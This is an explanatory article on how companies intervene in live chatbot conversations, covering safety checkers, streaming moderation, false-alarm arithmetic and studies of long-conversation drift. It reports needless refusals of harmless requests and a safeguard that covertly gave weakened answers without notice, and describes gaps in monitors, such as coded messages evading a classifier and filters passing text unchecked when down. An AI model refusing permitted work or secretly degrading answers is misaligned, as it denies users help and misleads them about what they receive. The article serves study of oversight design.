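# Intervening in live chatbot conversations and the effect on users

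## What does it mean to intervene in a chatbot conversation while it is going on?

A chatbot answers typed messages with text from a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that run chatbots check the replies for mistakes and dangerous content, and sometimes act on what they find while the user is still in the conversation. They may block a message, hold a reply back, cut it off partway, send a correction afterwards, pass the conversation to a different model or put a person in the chatbot's place. Each of these is an intervention in a live conversation because something in that conversation triggers it and it changes what that user receives.

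The options depend heavily on timing, and the timing depends on how a chatbot produces its replies.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A conversation consists of *turns*, each of which is one message from the user or the chatbot. The model starts afresh for every reply, although the conversation feels continuous to the user. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, calls each request "independent and stateless" and gives a knock-knock joke as an example. To get the next line of the joke, the developer sends three messages together: the user's "knock knock", the chatbot's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange". Without the first two, the model would receive only the word "Orange". The earlier turns that the software sends back to the model for each new reply are called the *conversation history*. OpenAI can also store the history on its own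 servers, but the earlier turns still count as input, and the company bills for them again each time.

The company's software assembles the conversation history as a list of turns, and it can drop or add a turn before the model writes its next reply. The user's screen shows a separate record, which may no longer match the list after an intervention.

The model reads and writes in *tokens*. In English a token comes to about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. For each new token the model computes how probable every candidate is, given all the text so far, and the software draws one. That token joins the text and the step repeats. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, write the rule as

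xᵢ₊₁ ~ p(· | x₁, …, xᵢ)

which means that token number i+1 is a random draw from a probability distribution p that depends on all the tokens before it. When the first sentence of a reply is ready, the last sentence does not yet exist, and nobody can check it.

The software can wait for the final token and deliver the whole reply at once, or it can pass on each piece as soon as the model has written it, which is called *streaming*. In OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a streamed one-line joke arrives as a piece with no text, then twelve pieces of text starting with "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms", then an empty piece to finish. A chat window adds each piece to the last, so the user sees the reply appear gradually.

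The wait before the first piece of a response is called *time to first token*. *Reducing latency*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as the time from when the prompt is sent to the first token of the response. What matters to the user is when the first piece appears on the screen, which can be noticeably later because some models write internal reasoning tokens before the visible answer.

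### An invented example

In an invented conversation, a user mentions taking a cold remedy. The chatbot replies, the user sends another message, and the chatbot replies again. The user then asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to take for a headache. The chatbot gives the normal adult dose but doesn't mention that the cold remedy already contains paracetamol.

The reply is correct as an answer to the last question alone. *Paracetamol for adults*, from the British public health service (NHS), gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. But it warns against combining paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies, because the total can become dangerous. The Irish health service (HSE) also warns that people can accidentally take too much this way. A user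 who follows the chatbot's reply exactly and takes all eight tablets on top of the remedy will exceed the daily limit.

Correcting the error a minute late would help almost as much as correcting it immediately, but correcting it after the user had doubled up on medicine for two days would help much less. The NHS considers one extra dose unlikely to cause problems, but too much paracetamol can sometimes damage the liver, and anyone who has taken more than the packet allows should get medical advice.

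The faulty reply is 300 tokens long, or about 225 words. The first token appears 0.5 seconds after the user sends the question, and the model writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second, so the reply is complete at 6.5 seconds. At two seconds, 75 tokens, or about 56 words, are on the screen, and the dose may well be among them. Nobody reads as fast as the model writes, so the user is still near the top of the reply when the model finishes it.

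### Where someone can step in

Every intervention starts with a *checker*, a program, model or person that judges a message or a reply. Automatic checkers are also called guardrails, safety classifiers or monitors. The checkers in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* are AI systems smaller than the model they guard, and they detect requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful output. Checkers can miss harmful messages or replies and flag acceptable ones, as Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges. An intervention on an acceptable message or reply is a *false alarm*.

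The earliest point to intervene is before the model answers. A checker reads the user's message, and if it flags the message, the software blocks the reply. The user should then see a notice in place of the answer. PatternFly's *Conversation design guidelines*, written for products of the software company Red Hat, call for a clear message so that the user does not keep waiting for a reply.

A company can also let the model answer but change its instructions first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this response steering. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the software adds instructions to the system prompt, the text in which a company tells the model how to behave. Anthropic also lets developers insert a system message partway through a conversation and, in a test version, limit it to a single turn. The user sees an ordinary reply.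 In the paracetamol case, a checker that detected the cold remedy in the conversation history could trigger an instruction to ask about its ingredients, and the first answer might then include the warning.

The next chance to intervene comes after the model generates text and before the user sees it. A *held reply* is a reply, or part of one, that the software keeps from the user until a checker has approved it. The user waits longer, or sees text arrive in bursts, and then gets either the reply or a substitute. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, which covers the company's Azure service for OpenAI models, describes a default mode that holds text back while filters check it in chunks. Checking the whole paracetamol reply at once would leave the screen blank for 6.5 seconds plus the time the checker takes.

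In a *mid-reply stop*, the software cuts off a reply after text has begun to appear. The user sees the start of an answer, followed by nothing or by a notice. In the paracetamol example, a stop at the two-second mark could leave the user with the dose but without any cautions the model would have written after it. In the developer sample in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream ends with a refusal code after "Hello..". Whoever builds the chat window decides what happens to the fragment. PatternFly advises replacing it with a standard refusal or a suggestion of another topic. Fu and colleagues propose a less abrupt method, in which the software interrupts the model and prompts it to rewrite the harmful segment before continuing the reply.

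Stopping a reply partway through also affects later turns. Anthropic requires developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. If the chat window still shows the old text, the user may ask about words that are no longer in the model's history.

Two options remain after text reaches the user. In a *retraction*, the software removes text the user has already seen, which vanishes or turns into something else on screen. Microsoft's faster streaming mode, the Asynchronous Filter, shows text before the filters have verified it, so the application must be able to retract it. A *follow-up correction* leaves the original reply in place and adds a checked or corrected answer as a later turn, possibly after the user has asked about something else. Here it might read, "The cold remedy you mentioned may already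 contain paracetamol. Please check the label before you take any more."

Some checks cannot finish until the full reply has been generated. For example, if a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with a reply, the scores come only at that point. With streaming on, the paracetamol user would already have received all 225 words.

The remaining interventions change who or what is answering, and they can happen at any of these moments. In a *model switch*, also called routing or fallback, a different model answers one turn or all later turns. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users of the Claude apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they have turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. In a *human takeover*, a person replaces the chatbot partway through, and the user sees that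 person's messages, with or without an announcement. Human review alone is not a takeover, because the reviewer does not take part in the conversation. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, for example, suggests that developers set up an internal system for reviewing problem prompts.

### Visible, hidden, and neither

Users are told about some of these interventions but not others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June 2026, had both kinds. If a request touched on restricted areas of cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model answered and the user got a notice. If a request concerned the development of cutting-edge language models, such as the infrastructure for training them, Fable 5 still answered, but less well, and the user got no notice.

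The model's system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses its safety testing, originally listed three methods for this, as the programmer Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog. The first was modifying the prompt. The second was applying steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its output in some direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behaviour by training only a small number of its parameters or a small add-on.

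Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours. They argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't, but with this safeguard someone could get a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. The company apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. In the changelog entry for 11 June in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic calls the earlier arrangement the "initial version". Requests of this type are now visibly switched to another model, like the others.

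Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard on the day of release, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but users had no way to tell which answers it affected. Whether an intervention is visible or hidden therefore depends on what the user learns in the conversation. By that standard, a fair number of interventions are only partly visible. For example, when a reply is held for a safety check, the user can notice the delay but can't tell whether the cause is a check or a busy server.

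Changes made in training are not interventions in this sense, because they shape the model before a conversation starts and apply to everyone who uses it. For example, Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on how its models should respond to users who bring up self-harm, and passes what it learns to the team that trains them. Rewriting the system prompt for all users at once is not an intervention either. Fable 5's hidden safeguard is a borderline case because it used fine-tuning, which a company does in advance. It still counts as an intervention because it took effect only when it detected a certain kind of request.

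An intervention and the model's own behavior can look the same on the screen. Anthropic's guide for developers distinguishes refusals that a classifier imposes on a stream, which carry their own code, from refusals the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. A user who reads "I can't help with that" usually cannot tell which kind it is. Good advice can be just as hard to trace. If the chatbot's first reply about paracetamol had included a warning about the cold remedy, the user could not have told whether the warning came from training or from an instruction added at the last second.

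## Why is checking a conversation harder than checking a single answer?

Conversations are harder to check than single answers partly because earlier turns can change what a message means. A checker that read only the user's last question and the reply would have passed the faulty paracetamol answer, because the cold remedy came up several turns earlier. Length also makes checking harder, since each turn is another chance for a false alarm, the growing history takes more work to read, and the model may behave differently after fifty turns than after one.

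### The same request with a different history

Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) used *DailySafe*, a set of 195 test conversations, to measure how much one earlier message can matter. Each conversation has three or four user messages and some photographs. The user is always doing something ordinary, and one request is risky because of what happened before it. In one case, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it. The board looks empty by then, but the user hasn't said that anyone washed it.

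For 60 of the cases, the researchers wrote two versions that differed in one earlier user message. In a case about a garage, the clearance is 2.10 metres in both versions, but the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one and 2.00 metres high in the other. The final request, the photographs and the chatbot's earlier replies stayed the same. Four models answered both versions three times, which made 180 trials per model for each version. A judge model classified an answer as proceeding if it supported the user's plan, even if it added routine precautions.

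| Model | Proceeded, risk present | Proceeded, risk cleared | Interventions that changed to proceeding once the risk was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

Both versions of each pair end with the same request, so a checker that reads only that request must give them the same verdict and get one wrong. The four models also saw the earlier conversation, and they proceeded 64 to 72 percentage points more often when the risk had been cleared. The increase was still 57 to 66 points in the 30 pairs where the chatbot's earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements, which were less likely to hint at the right verdict.

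GPT-6 Sol supported a risky plan in about one trial in six. Claude Opus 5.5 withheld support from a safe plan in about one in four, though some of those answers may have been reasonable requests for more information. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, including its own. On 300 conversations from the main DailySafe test, its safety verdicts agreed with human verdicts 90% of the time.

These are large models, and checkers are usually much smaller than the models they guard. In the main test of 16 models, Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of the conversations safely, while two Qwen models with 8 billion parameters handled 2.9% and 6.2%. Deng and colleagues tried five published safety methods on the two small models, and the best result was 13%. Giving a verdict may be easier than writing safe advice, so a small model trained only to check might do better. Still, a checker that is given the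 history may miss the part that matters. The division into turns doesn't seem to cause the difficulty. When the researchers merged all the user's messages into one long request, the average safety rate across the 16 models only fell from 57.4% to 56.2%.

Sometimes the message just before a reply gives enough context to judge it. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated users with conditions such as depression and eating disorders talk to Replika, a companion app. The researchers judged each of 1,674 replies against the message it answered, because validating someone's feelings can be supportive in one exchange and harmful in another. They found 15.2% of the replies harmful.

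In other conversations, the information needed to understand a message appears much earlier. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reviewed real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not trigger.

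Context can also show that a message is harmless. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test prompts for checkers, includes results for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on finance questions. The product wrongly flagged 9% to 16% of acceptable requests when it checked the request alone, and 4% to 6% when it checked a "conversation", which here appears to mean the request and the model's reply. It also caught slightly more harmful requests when it checked the conversation, but still fewer than half.

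### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that sounds small for one message can be large for a conversation. Let f be the probability that a checker wrongly flags an acceptable turn. It passes that turn with probability 1 − f. If the verdicts are independent of each other, it passes all n turns of an acceptable conversation with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

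1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable turns and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one turn in an acceptable 30-turn conversation is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. With 100 turns, the chance is 39%. To keep it down to 1% for 30 turns, the checker could wrongly flag only about one acceptable turn in 3,000.

A checker's verdicts on the turns of a conversation are correlated, because the turns share a user, a subject and a vocabulary. A checker that rereads the history also sees much of the same text each time. The text that made it flag turn 12 is still in the history at turn 13, so one refusal can lead to another.

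This clustering changes how false alarms are spread across conversations, but not their average number, which is n × f, or 150 for every 1,000 conversations of 30 turns. Those false alarms would affect 15% of conversations if none had more than one, but only 0.5% if they occurred on every turn of the same few conversations. If false alarms are independent, they affect 14% of conversations, which is close to the 15% upper limit.

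Suppose that nine in ten conversations are about everyday subjects and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, while the tenth is about something like nursing or crime fiction and has a rate of 4.1%. The average rate is 0.5%. Over 30 turns, 3% of the everyday conversations and 72% of the others would get at least one false alarm. That is about 10% of all conversations, compared with 14% if every conversation had the average rate. But a nurse who uses the chatbot for work would get a false alarm in most conversations of that length.

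Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) show the clustering in practice in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Their checker, built at the digital health company Sword Health, rereads the whole conversation after each user message to look for risk of self-harm or of harm to others. They ran it on 400 conversations between language models and simulated patients, and five licensed psychologists labelled the patients' messages. The checker wrongly flagged 4% of the safe messages. For the median conversation length of 13 turns, the formula predicts a false alarm in 41% of safe conversations, or 25% if only seven of those turns came from the patient. False alarms actually occurred in 15% of them. The comparison is rough, since the 4% also covers safe messages in conversations that turned risky at another point, but the false alarms evidently fell in fewer conversations than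 independence would predict.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are wrong

Dangerous turns are rare in ordinary use, and rarity affects how far anyone can trust an alarm. Suppose that 1 turn in 10,000 is harmful and the checker catches 95% of those, with the same false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A million turns then contain 100 harmful ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of roughly 5,095 alarms are right, or about 2%. In general, if p is the share of harmful turns and s the share of them that the checker catches, the share of correct alarms is

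s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

A company that blocked the reply at every alarm would interrupt more than fifty harmless turns for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful turns instead of 95 would barely change that ratio. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut false alarms to roughly one in 10,000 harmless turns, about a fiftieth of the rate in the example.

A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some dangers. When GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI initially estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also said such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

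Risky conversations are more common on a chatbot for people who seek psychological help. Stamatis and colleagues randomly drew 600 conversations from 20,000 on Ash, a chatbot of this kind. Clinicians who did not know an automatic judge's verdicts found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of the 600, or 1%. The judge had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.8%, yet barely half of its 11 alarms were right. If one conversation in 10,000 were risky, the same error rates would mean that only about 1% of alarms were right. Six cases are too few to show how often the judge misses a risky conversation, and it may catch as few as 54% of them. The company also used this judge to select conversations for clinicians to review afterwards, when a wrong alarm takes some of a clinician's time but interrupts nobody.

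A second check can remove many false alarms before they affect the user. In the Sword Health system, a small classifier flags messages liberally, and a larger model then reviews only the flagged ones to rule out, for example, figures of speech or accounts of past events. In the calculation above, the second model would read about 5,095 turns out of a million. If it confirmed 95% of the real dangers and 5% of the false alarms, 340 alarms would remain, and about 27% of them would be correct. However, the two stages together would catch 90 of the 100 harmful turns instead of 95. The improvement also depends on the two models making different mistakes, which is doubtful if they learned from similar data.

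### Judging one message or the whole conversation

A checker that reads the entire history can judge either the newest message or the conversation as a whole. The same system can appear to perform very differently depending on which judgment its developers score.

Areias and colleagues scored their system on both individual messages and whole conversations. It caught 57% of the risky messages and 92% of the risky conversations. The second figure is higher because one correct alarm anywhere in a risky conversation counts as success. The false-alarm rate is also higher for conversations (15% against 4%), because one wrong alarm is enough for a safe conversation to be counted as risky.

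The 92% figure overstates how useful the system would be to a company that wants to intervene during a conversation, because it counts late alarms as full successes. In 264 risky conversations, the system's first alarm came at the same turn as the psychologists' first label in 55% of cases, one turn later in 14%, and two or more turns later in 21%. In these late cases, the chatbot had already answered the message that first worried a psychologist.

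But the turn at which a conversation becomes risky is partly a matter of opinion. When at least two psychologists saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same turn 61% of the time and more than one turn apart in a quarter of cases. The researchers counted a message as risky if any one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, the share of alarms about harm to others that counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%, although the system's verdicts had not changed. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains who decided which alarms were false.

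In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to find the turn at which a conversation becomes unsafe. They had models play companions, such as friends or partners, in conversations with simulated users, and a judge model located the first unsafe reply. The conversation through that reply became an unsafe training example, and the same conversation cut one reply earlier became a safe one. The two differ only in the last exchange, so the checker cannot tell them apart by recognising a risky subject.

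The checker's published scores on 857 test examples imply that it caught 74% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model given the same safety policy and no special training, caught 94% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 73% of the safe ones. Both would presumably flag a smaller share of safe conversations in ordinary chat, because many of the safe test examples stopped just before something went wrong. But 62% of the test examples were unsafe, while almost all real traffic is harmless, so a far larger share of the alarms would be wrong in real use.

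### What rereading the history costs

A checker that takes the history into account has to read it, and the history grows with every turn. Take a conversation of 30 turns with 300 tokens each. A checker that reads only the newest turn reads 30 × 300 = 9,000 tokens in all. A checker that starts again from the beginning at every turn reads 300 tokens the first time, 600 the second and 9,000 the last:

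300 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 300 × 465 = 139,500 tokens

At 30 turns, the second checker's total is 15.5 times the first's. At 60 turns, the totals are 18,000 for the first and 549,000 for the second, which is 30.5 times as many. Doubling the conversation's length doubles the first checker's work and roughly quadruples the second's.

Most of this work is repetition that the software can avoid. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it computes a set of numbers for every token. In the models behind most chatbots, those numbers depend only on the token and the ones before it, so adding a new turn doesn't change them. The software can save them in a key-value cache and compute only the numbers for the 300 new tokens. Over 30 turns, the checker then processes 9,000 tokens from scratch instead of 139,500.

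A checker that stores its earlier results still does more work than one that ignores the history, because the model compares each new token with all the stored ones. Over the whole conversation, starting again at every turn takes about 425 million comparisons per layer, using stored results takes about 40 million, and reading each turn alone takes just over one million. The stored results also take up memory for as long as the company keeps them, and a checker cannot use the chat model's stored results unless it is the same model. If the company edits or removes an early turn, as it may have to after a refusal, the results stored after that point become useless and the checker must process the conversation again from there.

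A checker can use fewer resources by reading only the last few turns. With a limit of four, checking the 30-turn conversation takes 34,200 tokens and no storage. In the paracetamol example, however, the user mentions the cold remedy in the first turn and the faulty reply is the sixth turn, so the checker would start at the third and miss the remedy.

A company can also condense what matters for safety into a short note. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" in ChatGPT for dangers that become clear only over several messages. So far they cover self-harm and harm to others. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But the writer of any summary, human or machine, must decide what is important before knowing what the user will ask next. For example, a cold remedy the user mentioned might not seem worth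 noting until they ask about paracetamol.

To save computation, Areias and colleagues used a classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, to reread the full conversation, and ran a larger model only after an alarm. They left measuring the cost and delay for later work.

### How behaviour drifts

Companies usually test a model on single questions or short exchanges, but it may behave differently in longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but respond less safely after many more messages.

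*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how a long history affects models that play a character. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and ran each model without a role for comparison. Every conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, each made up of a user message and a reply. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user sent everyday requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe.

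The researchers then took each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full one, and added a test question at the end. The questions were the same at every point, so a change in the answers had to come from the history. One set of 450 questions tested for refusals by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script (stop a computer program).

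As the conversations went on, the models gradually dropped their characters and returned towards their ordinary behaviour, especially when the user was asking for practical help. They also refused harmful requests more often, which brought them closer to the level of the same models without a role. Needless refusals rose in the interviews but fell in the conversations about everyday tasks. Google's Gemma 3, playing a witch from a television series, answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show when there was no earlier conversation, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview. A company that checks only for dangerous replies would miss this kind of drift, because the refusal contains nothing harmful.

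The conversations were artificial and longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The models date from 2025. Larger models stayed in character better, but the data do not show clearly whether size also limits the rise in needless refusals. The experiment does establish that length alone cannot predict which way a model will drift, because the same number of rounds raised or lowered needless refusals depending on what the user talked about.

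More failures in longer conversations do not necessarily mean that the model is getting worse. In the companion experiments by Liao and colleagues, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% when the companion replied once to 28.1% when it replied seven times, averaged over ten models. The simulated users had instructions to pressure the companion, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, 84% were still safe after the first reply, so a check at the start would have missed them. But longer conversations also give the companion more chances to fail. About 40% of the first failures came at the second or third reply, 28% at the fourth or fifth and 16% at the sixth or seventh. If the models had been steadily deteriorating, more of the first failures should have come at the later replies. One possible reason for the decline is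 that the weaker models had already failed by then.

The checker may also become less accurate as the conversation gets longer. Areias and colleagues found no significant drop in their system's accuracy between conversations of up to 10 turns, 11 to 18 turns, and 19 or more. But only 47 of the 400 conversations were in the longest group, and simulated conversations that had not ended naturally within 50 turns were left out.

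## How can a reply be checked before or while the user reads it?

Checking a reply takes time. The software can hold the whole reply until the check is finished, release it in chunks after checking each one, or stream it immediately and run the check in parallel. The choice affects how long the user waits and how much unchecked text reaches the screen.

### Holding the whole reply

If the software holds the whole reply, the checker can read all of it before the user sees any. In the paracetamol example, the model finishes writing at 6.5 seconds, so with a one-second check the whole reply appears at 7.5 seconds. Waiting until the end also means the checker can notice what is missing, such as the warning about the cold remedy, because an unfinished reply might still include it.

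In July 2024 the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, decided to check complete answers. Testers had provoked bad answers that the developers didn't think they could prevent by rewording the model's instructions, according to *Output guardrails* (2024), the record of the decision. The developers considered a separate check for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive, and instead chose a single check in which OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the answer with all the rules at once. If the answer fails, the user gets a general message that doesn't name the rule. The developers planned to watch false alarms closely, because blocking good answers would make the service less useful. They were willing to miss some bad answers during a closed pilot.

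When a reply is held until it has been checked, writing it usually takes longer than checking it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a guide to its guardrail software, reports timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first token took 3.68 seconds on average without streaming and 0.55 seconds with it. But the streaming set-up showed users each chunk before checking it, so these timings compare a complete reply with unchecked text. If each chunk were held until it passed the check, the first text would take longer than 0.55 seconds to appear.

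### Releasing the reply in chunks

The software can shorten the wait by checking the beginning of a reply while the model writes the rest. Suppose it collects 50 tokens at a time and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The first chunk of the paracetamol reply is ready at 1.5 seconds and appears at 1.7 seconds. The second appears at 2.7 seconds, and the sixth and last at 6.7 seconds. In general, if the first token takes t seconds, a chunk has c tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and a check takes d seconds, the first words appear after

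t + c/v + d

seconds. After that, the checks cause no further stalls as long as d is less than c/v, because the checker finishes each chunk before the next is ready. If checking is slower than writing, the chunks queue up. With a 1.2-second check, the first chunk would appear at 2.7 seconds and the last at 8.7, which is later than if the software had held the whole reply for a single one-second check.

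The time saved depends on the model continuing to write during the check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured the delay from a checker that releases a reply sentence by sentence. They replayed replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. When the model paused for every check, the reply finished 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds late. When it kept writing, only the last check delayed the reply, by 36 milliseconds. The checker kept up with writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320, the model wrote chunks slightly faster than the checker could read them, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

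Like Azure, Amazon Bedrock, a service through which developers use AI models, holds chunks by default. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls this default *synchronous mode*. The software collects one or more chunks and applies the developer's policies before sending the text on.

Smaller chunks can reach the user sooner, but they give each check less context. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about nine words, for Bedrock's agents, so the paracetamol reply would need about 24 checks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default of 200 tokens, which would need only two checks. But if NVIDIA's software held those chunks for checking, the first words would appear at 4.7 seconds instead of 1.7.

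A sentence can also be split across two chunks, and neither half may look wrong alone. NVIDIA's software therefore gives the checker the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk along with the new one. When the checker reads tokens 201 to 400, for example, it also rereads tokens 151 to 200. It doesn't see anything earlier, such as a cold remedy mentioned at the start of the conversation, unless the developer supplies the history separately.

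Even with the full history, releasing the reply in chunks would not reliably prevent the paracetamol error. The dose may well be in the first or second chunk, and a checker would have no reason to block it there, because the warning could still follow. By the time the last chunk arrives without the warning, the user has the other five. The software could still hold the last chunk and add the missing warning. It could also withhold any dose until the warning has appeared, but for this reply that would mean holding nearly everything.

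Holding a reply also doesn't guarantee that it was checked. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* explained that if Azure's filters were down or too slow, the request would still complete unfiltered. The user would see an ordinary reply, while the developer's software would receive an error message in the data, which Microsoft advised developers to look for.

### Streaming at once and checking in parallel

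With parallel checking, the first words of the paracetamol reply appear at 0.5 seconds, just as they would without a checker. The software sends each piece of text immediately and acts only if the checker later finds a problem. Bedrock's *asynchronous mode* then blocks the chunks that follow, but the user already has the earlier ones. This mode cannot mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, presumably because masking has to happen before the text is sent.

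Microsoft guarantees that Azure's Asynchronous Filter will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, which is about 250 tokens or 190 words. The whole paracetamol reply is only about 1,200 characters, or 300 tokens. If something objectionable appeared at token 25, the signal could come as late as token 275. At 50 tokens a second, that would be five seconds later, with almost the entire reply on the screen. The signal may come sooner, since 1,000 characters is the approximate upper limit.

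While the reply streams, Azure also sends reports giving the character position up to which the filters have finished checking, so an application can tell which text is still unchecked. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words start to arrive, then a report covering character positions 65 to 1,056 identifies protected material and the stream ends.

Microsoft (2023) restricted the Asynchronous Filter to approved customers because it could let harmful text through, but now any customer can turn it on. The company suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. NVIDIA's software, by contrast, shows each chunk before checking it unless the developer changes the setting.

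The table compares the arrangements for the 300-token paracetamol reply.

| Arrangement | First words | Last words | What the user can see of a flagged passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | All of it |
| Hold the whole reply, 1 s check | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | Nothing |
| Hold 50-token chunks, 0.2 s check | 1.7 s | 6.7 s | Earlier chunks, but not the one that fails |
| Parallel check, Azure's window | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | The passage and up to about 1,000 more characters |

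These timings don't depend on what the checker looks for. Azure's standard filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and would probably pass the paracetamol reply in either mode. To catch the error, the company would need a checker that can assess advice about medicines and takes the earlier turns into account.

### Judging a reply that isn't finished

A checker that works on chunks or in parallel has to judge text before the text is complete, which is difficult even for a program that only looks for banned words. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, gives the example of a rule that blocks any reply containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The model writes "color", which matches until the next piece, "s", turns it into "colors". Later the model writes "color" again, followed by a space, which confirms the match. When "shape" arrives, the software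 has to withhold it immediately, although the next letter might have turned it into "shapes".

Frost proved that a program can check a reply for listed patterns piece by piece and always block it at the same point as a program that rereads the entire reply each time a piece arrives. But the guarantee covers only those patterns, so a paraphrase would pass. Checking for meaning requires a trained model.

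A checker trained on complete replies works badly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *From Judgment to Interference* and built the *Streaming Content Monitor*, a checker for unfinished text. They collected more than 43,000 labelled replies from an existing safety dataset and from a model without safety training. After they discarded replies with inconsistent labels, about 29,000 prompt-reply pairs remained, of which about 12,800 had harmful replies.

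To train a monitor to judge each token, the researchers needed labels for individual words. They tried asking a capable model to pick out the harmful ones and comparing how likely each token was in censored and uncensored versions of the same model, but neither method gave sensible labels. They then had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or benign, and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. This is crude, because in a sentence about mixing a poison in a kitchen bowl, "kitchen" and "bowl" would both count as harmful. But each token's score also depends on the prompt and the preceding text, so the monitor doesn't have to treat "kitchen" as harmful everywhere.

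During training, the monitor learned to score individual tokens and, from the last token, the reply as a whole. The researchers combined three penalties for mistakes:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong verdicts on tokens and L_hol penalises wrong verdicts on the whole reply, while α and β set the weights. L_logic penalises contradictions between the two levels, because a harmful reply should contain at least one harmful token. If c_hol is the monitor's probability that the reply is harmful and c_tok is its highest score for any token, then

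L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

If the monitor gives the whole reply a 0.9 probability of harm but no token scores above 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.19 and the penalty is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Training therefore teaches the monitor to use what it learns from complete replies when it scores single tokens. In use, the monitor drops the whole-reply score, scores each token as it arrives and stops the reply after k harmful tokens.

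Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier built on the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The table's last column shows the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of harmful replies caught. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for benign replies.

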